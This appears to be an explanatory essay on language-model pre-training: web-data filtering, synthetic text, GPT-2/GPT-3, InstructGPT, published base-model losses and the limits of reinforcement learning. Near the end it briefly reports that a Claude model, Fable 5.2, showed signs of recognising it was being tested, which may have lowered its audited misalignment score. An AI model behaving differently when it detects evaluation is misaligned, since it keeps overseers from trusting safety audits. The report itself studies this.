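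This budget is less than a fifty-thousandth of Gopher's, and Patel and Han doubt that the ratio holds for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from seeing only the best text, while a large one may learn more from a bigger, messier corpus. Many improvements to models also help mainly at large scale, by keeping training stable or fitting it into memory, and these small experiments would not reveal those benefits. Benchmark scores are also noisier than loss, although repeated runs with different seeds reduced this problem.

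The gain from data also reflects both broader collection and better filtering. Villalobos and colleagues looked only at selection, which may be why they expected modest gains from it.

Filtering leaves less text, so the model has to repeat more of it during training. Muennighoff's group kept the quarter of a corpus that a Wikipedia-trained model predicted best and trained on it nearly twice, which improved results on downstream tasks. Removing duplicates left even less text, which the model was trained on four times, and did not improve results. Filtering so strictly that the model needs dozens of passes may do more harm than good.

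Scaling laws can change with the text. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies the effects of removing duplicates, filtering and rewriting, using more than 2,000 models trained on 23 corpora. A law fitted to one version of a web corpus may therefore poorly predict how much text a developer needs from another.

### Text written by models

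Language models can produce text much faster than people can. OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, or about 36 trillion a year. Developers have made synthetic training text mainly by having models rewrite existing web pages in a cleaner or more varied form, or write new material such as textbooks and exercises. About 40 percent of the training data for Microsoft's 2024 model Phi-4 was synthetic.

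The main worry is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of other models gradually lose the variety of human writing. Suppose a word makes up one in 10,000 tokens of human text, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly generates 10,000 tokens. The chance that the word never appears is about 37 percent. If it never appears, a second model trained only on this output cannot learn the word, and neither can later models trained only on the second model's output. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain many rarer words and facts.

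Villalobos and colleagues describe the evidence on synthetic data up to 2024 as mixed. Shumailov's group had found that repeatedly training models on model output made their text more uniform and less realistic, and others had found that loss fell more slowly as the amount of synthetic data grew. Mixing in human text reduced these problems because it keeps supplying the rare words and facts that the models would otherwise lose.

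More recent evidence suggests that the kind of synthetic text matters. In controlled experiments in 2025, Kang and colleagues found that rephrased web text did not degrade models, but textbook-style text did when it made up a large share of the training data. A plausible reason is that a rephrased page keeps the facts and much of the variety of the original, whereas a model writing a textbook can only draw on what it has already learned. These experiments covered a single round of synthetic training, so they do not rule out collapse over several generations.

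Rewriting therefore lets developers get more training data from existing text, but it still needs human text to start from. Generating wholly new material has worked best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. The check adds information the model lacked, namely which of its attempts are correct. It is less clear how to do this for history or ordinary conversation. Patel and Han, who did not test synthetic data, consider its value a crucial open question, because developers can improve a fixed collection only so much by selecting from it.

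### Whether such a corpus is still unannotated

Filtered web text is still unannotated in the original sense, because nobody has labelled it for training, but human judgement has influenced which pages it includes. The upvotes behind OpenWebText are a rough rating of each page, made for another purpose. The later filters learned to predict which pages improve a model. With either method, a limited number of judgements can sort billions of pages, so a larger corpus does not require more annotation.

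Rewritten text is further from the original idea of training on unannotated text. The model that rewrites it has usually been post-trained on human demonstrations and preferences, which affects what it keeps and how it phrases it. Annotators therefore influence the corpus indirectly, even though they haven't labelled any of it.

The term "unannotated" hardly fits synthetic problems with checked answers. A program marks each solution as correct or incorrect, which is effectively a label, and the developer trains on the solutions that pass. Unlike with the Penn Treebank, a person does not have to supply each label.

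## Capability from prediction alone: GPT-3 and the base models since

GPT-1 could classify film reviews before any fine-tuning, just by predicting the next word. OpenAI's next two models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), could do many more tasks this way. A user describes the task in ordinary text, and the model's continuation is the answer. The model's weights don't change, and nobody has to collect a training set for the task.

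### GPT-2: tasks already present in web text

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues pointed out that web pages contain many tasks with their solutions. For example, an article may quote a French sentence and then translate it, so a model that predicts the page well has to learn something about translation. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on 40 GB of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

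They then tested the models zero-shot, with prompts that contained the task but no solved examples. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article, because people online often write this abbreviation ("too long; didn't read") before a summary. On CoQA, a set of conversations about short passages, the largest model reached an F1 score of 55, matching or beating three of four baseline systems without using CoQA's 127,000 training examples. The best fine-tuned system, based on BERT, was close to the human score of 89.

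Other results were poor. The summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article. Without a passage to consult, the largest model answered 4.1 percent of factual questions correctly, and the smallest less than 1 percent. But the largest model still underfitted its training text, which gave OpenAI a reason to build a bigger one.

### GPT-3: solved examples in the prompt

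*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large as GPT-2. Much of the paper concerns few-shot use, in which the prompt includes some solved examples:

```
Decide whether each film review is favourable or unfavourable.
The plot made no sense. → unfavourable
I laughed from start to finish. → favourable
Two hours I will never get back. →
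```

The most probable continuation should be "unfavourable". Without the second and third lines, the prompt would be zero-shot. Brown and colleagues usually gave between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted within GPT-3's 2,048-token limit.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of them on TriviaQA (quiz questions) and LAMBADA (supplying the last word of a passage).

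| Parameters | TriviaQA, zero-shot | TriviaQA, few-shot | LAMBADA, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4.2 | 7.0 | 22.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.7 | 32.1 | 57.0 |
| 13 billion | 41.8 | 57.5 | 81.3 |
| 175 billion | 64.3 | 71.2 | 86.4 |

The largest GPT-3 model scored higher on TriviaQA than a fine-tuned system that could search Wikipedia, which scored 68.0. It averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE with 32 examples for each task, compared with 69.0 for BERT-Large after fine-tuning on the full training sets. The best fine-tuned model scored 89.0.

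GPT-3 was weakest at comparing two sentences and at close reading. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4 percent, no better than chance. On English exams for Chinese high-school students, it scored 46.8 percent, about half the score of the best fine-tuned system. Brown and colleagues suspected that left-to-right prediction was part of the cause, since such tasks often require rereading the text.

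The models' arithmetic improved abruptly with size. The 13-billion-parameter model solved about half of the two-digit additions, and the largest model solved all of them. The largest model's accuracy fell to 80 percent with three digits, 26 percent with four and 9 percent with five. A search of the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions found only 17, so the model had apparently learned a procedure for adding, though an unreliable one, rather than simply memorising the answers.

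Some of the other scores may be too high because a bug in the filter left some benchmark questions in the training text, and OpenAI could not afford to retrain the model. Brown and colleagues compared scores on clean and suspect questions and found little difference on most benchmarks.

### Prediction as compression

Training a model to predict words can also produce the ability to add numbers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes modern AI methods as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large corpus. A compressor and a predictor are equivalent because a coding program can store each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and a second copy of the model can then recover the text exactly.

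With the invented probabilities used earlier to explain the loss, encoding the five words after "Rain" in "Rain fell on the empty street" would take 14.3 bits. A model that gave equal probability to each of 40,000 words would need 76. A lower loss therefore means a smaller compressed file, and a model can shrink the file only by finding regularities in the text. It can first use spelling, common phrases and grammar, but to shrink the file further, it has to use facts, intentions and chains of reasoning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given the example of a detective novel that names the culprit on its last page, where a model has to follow the plot to predict the name well.

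The argument is strongest for a perfect predictor, and real models can lower their loss in easier ways than by understanding the text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a culprit's name, and understanding the plot raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The average loss falls by ln 9 / 10,000, or about 0.0002 nats per token. Predicting punctuation slightly better could lower it as much. The argument explains why understanding would help, but experiments are needed to show whether a particular model has acquired any.

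A 2024 study compared 31 public language models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Average scores rose almost linearly as the models compressed external text into fewer bits per character, with a correlation of about −0.95. This trend can hold only over a limited range, since no model can score above 100 percent. An earlier comparison on 74 multiple-choice tasks found that perplexity predicted few-shot performance regardless of model size.

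Scores on individual abilities track the loss less closely than average scores do. Bradley, Biderman and Koyejo (2024) traced this partly to how multiple-choice tests convert probabilities into scores, with each step weakening the link to scale. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.30 and "Sydney" 0.10, so it is marked correct. A better-trained model gives them 0.35 and 0.40. Its loss on the right answer is lower, at 1.05 instead of 1.20, but it is marked wrong because it gives "Sydney" the higher probability.

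### InstructGPT: a little annotation after pre-training

A base model continues a text, which is not always what its user wants. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might produce a list of similar requests, because such lists occur on the web. OpenAI corrected this with annotated data. The method, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), has three stages:

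| Stage | Prompts | What annotators supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 13,000 | A good response to each prompt |
| Training a reward model to predict human preferences | 33,000 | A ranking of four to nine responses to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning, with the reward model scoring the responses | 31,000 | Nothing further |

About 40 contractors did the work. At 1,000 tokens per demonstration, they would have written 13 million tokens, less than a twenty-thousandth of the 300 billion used to pre-train GPT-3. The two training stages for the largest model took less than 2 percent of the computation used for pre-training.

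Human judges preferred the result, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 percent of comparisons. They preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The judges were rating how well the models followed instructions, so their preferences don't show that InstructGPT had more knowledge. Its scores fell on several standard benchmarks until Ouyang and colleagues mixed next-word prediction on pre-training text into the last stage of training. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says that pre-training gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge.

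Post-training has since grown much larger. Anthropic, for example, now runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Outsiders could not easily tell how much pre-training and post-training each contributed, because the leading companies did not publish the losses of their base models.

### The losses of 13 OpenAI models

That changed on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published the log-perplexity (the loss) of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of code from its codebase that it had held back from training. Anthropic replied in December with its own figures. The scores in the table below are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks run on the models after post-training. The scores and the more precise losses come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*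 (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' data.

| Model | Loss of the base model | Capability score of the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.37 for the correct next token, and a loss of 0.732 corresponds to 0.48. Code is more predictable than prose, so these losses are lower than those of models tested on web text.

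GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which learn in post-training to write out long chains of thought before answering. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, three Anthropic models from 2024 and 2025, also share a loss, but they score 130, 133 and 140.5. GPT-4.5's base model predicted code better than o3's, but GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3.

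*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. That conclusion probably understates what pre-training contributed. A developer can use better data and methods to reach the same loss with a smaller, cheaper model, and a chart of loss against date would not show that improvement. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against training computation, which would show it.

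Other evidence also points to post-training in those years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the same in three of four measures. The exception was a programming test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that reinforcement learning had not focused on. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, adds that Anthropic's models did not begin improving faster until late 2025. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, which would make sense if the doubling came when that company began large-scale reinforcement learning.

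### Why the loss began to fall faster

In 2026, pretraining loss began to fall faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The speed-up may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. On this view, the fall in 2026 partly reflects a backlog of research, so its slope is a poor guide to the future. gw offers this as the default explanation but does not claim it is certain.

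Anthropic's figures are a useful comparison, because a backlog at OpenAI would not affect them. They are in different units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. By November 2026 it was 0.237 for the best released model and 0.225 for an internal one, a fall of 0.031 a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the internal model. Anthropic's pre-training progress also sped up, but by less than a factor of two, so much of OpenAI's sharper break may be particular to OpenAI.

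Larger computing budgets do not seem to be the main cause at Anthropic. The company says that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations of training computation, at most 2.6 times as much as Meta's largest Llama 3 model from 2024. Jared Kaplan, whose group published the 2020 scaling laws and who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, credits better algorithms in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

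Capability scores did not start rising anywhere near seven times faster in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. The loss measures how well a base model predicts each token directly, while a benchmark score also depends on what the finished model achieves with a long chain of reasoning.

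### Doubts about the measurements

The loss per token depends on how a model's tokenizer divides the text. The example sentence about rain had a total loss of 9.90 over five tokens, or 1.98 each. Suppose a second model gave the sentence the same overall probability, but its tokenizer split "empty" and "street" in two. Its total loss would also be 9.90, but over seven tokens, or 1.41 each, so it would seem much better even though it predicted the sentence equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing loss per token directly would favour Anthropic's. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem.

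OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, so uncorrected figures would hide some real improvement between the two models. In that case, the tokenizer change would partly explain the flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but not the equal losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3.

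The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an accident of measurement. The set contains only code, and recent models train on more code, so they could have improved at predicting it without improving as much at anything else.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 base models that anyone can download, using a measure that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The models were tested on code, web text and miscellaneous documents, all written after their training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, so for these models code was a reasonable stand-in for text in general.

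Ivanov's main purpose was to estimate how fast models improve when the quality of the base model stays the same. The models had between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and developers released them between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted the equation

capability score = a + b × loss of the base model + c × release date

It explained 90 percent of the variation in scores, with c = 6.9 points a year. That is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved over the same period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. About half of the progress would therefore have continued if base models had stopped getting better at prediction, and the other half was associated with better prediction.

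The number c measures the effect of everything other than the loss that changed over time. This is mainly post-training, but it would also include any change in pre-training data that improved benchmark scores without lowering the loss. The estimate varied more when Ivanov looked at a single company's models, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models. If developers could no longer improve their base models, they might put more effort into post-training and progress faster than the estimate implies.

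### Could learning from reward replace pre-training?

At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Sutskever said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet, and he called data the fossil fuel of AI. He named agents, synthetic data and more computation when answering as possible successors. The shortage of text is real, but he gave no date for the end of pre-training, and the losses of 2026 show that two of the leading companies were still improving their base models two years later.

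In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, proposed a successor to training on human data. They argue that human data limits what a system can learn because it contains no discoveries that people have not yet made. In their view, future agents should learn mostly from the results of their own actions over long periods, with rewards based on measurements such as heart rate or exam results instead of human ratings. They expect the amount of such experience to eventually far exceed the amount of human data.

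Their best precedent is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, without any human games. In Go, even two players who choose random legal moves finish with a winner, so there is a reward to learn from in the first game. Language tasks rarely provide a reward so early. Suppose the right answer to a question is ten tokens long and a model with random weights picks each token from a vocabulary of 40,000. It will produce the answer about once in 10^46 attempts. A pre-trained model that succeeds once in 100 attempts gets a reward to learn from almost immediately. Rewards are also as sparse as labels, since an attempt of 10,000 tokens may receive only a single mark, right or wrong.

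Successful systems outside games have therefore started from pre-trained models. AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton cite, was built around a pre-trained language model. It learned from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without any human demonstrations, which InstructGPT had used in its first stage. R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, but it had started from a base model pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

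A narrower dispute is about whether reinforcement learning teaches a base model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. With a success rate of p per attempt, the chance of solving a problem within k attempts is

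1 − (1 − p)^k

The invented example below shows what such a test can reveal.

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 20% | 90% |
| Success rate on problem B | 2% | 0% |
| Average solved with 1 attempt | 11% | 45% |
| Average solved with 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning has made models far more useful, but the base model can solve more problems if it has enough attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On 30 problems from the AIME, a competition for American school students, a base model with 1,024 attempts solved every problem that the trained version solved, plus four more. They concluded that current reinforcement learning methods mostly make a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce. Fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's solutions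 did let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) supports this reading. Rewarding a Qwen model at random raised its score on a mathematics test by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the ability must have come from earlier training. Random rewards did little for Llama models.

One objection is that a base model given many attempts can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. By that measure, the trained models stayed ahead even with many attempts. However, Yue's group had checked by hand some of the problems that were solved most rarely, and found that most had at least one sound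 solution among the attempts. Guessing also cannot explain the results in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

A second reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. On some puzzles the starting model failed in every attempt, while the trained one nearly always succeeded. On mathematics, where the starting model was already strong, the advantage often disappeared when both models had many attempts. Reinforcement learning can evidently add abilities, at least where pre-training covered a task poorly. However, the starting model had already learned from a larger model's reasoning, so the trained model's abilities did not come from reward alone.

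All these experiments used far less reinforcement learning than the leading companies do. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 shows how much post-training can add at the same loss, but not whether o3's abilities were new or already present but rare in the base model. That distinction may not matter much to a user who gets one answer.

The quality of the base model may also affect how well later training works. In Anthropic's audits of four recent Claude models, the average score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan takes this as early evidence that better pre-trained models generalise better from alignment training. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of recognising that it was being tested, which could have lowered its score.

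Further progress might depend less on pre-training than past progress did, even if it still starts from a model trained to predict text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.
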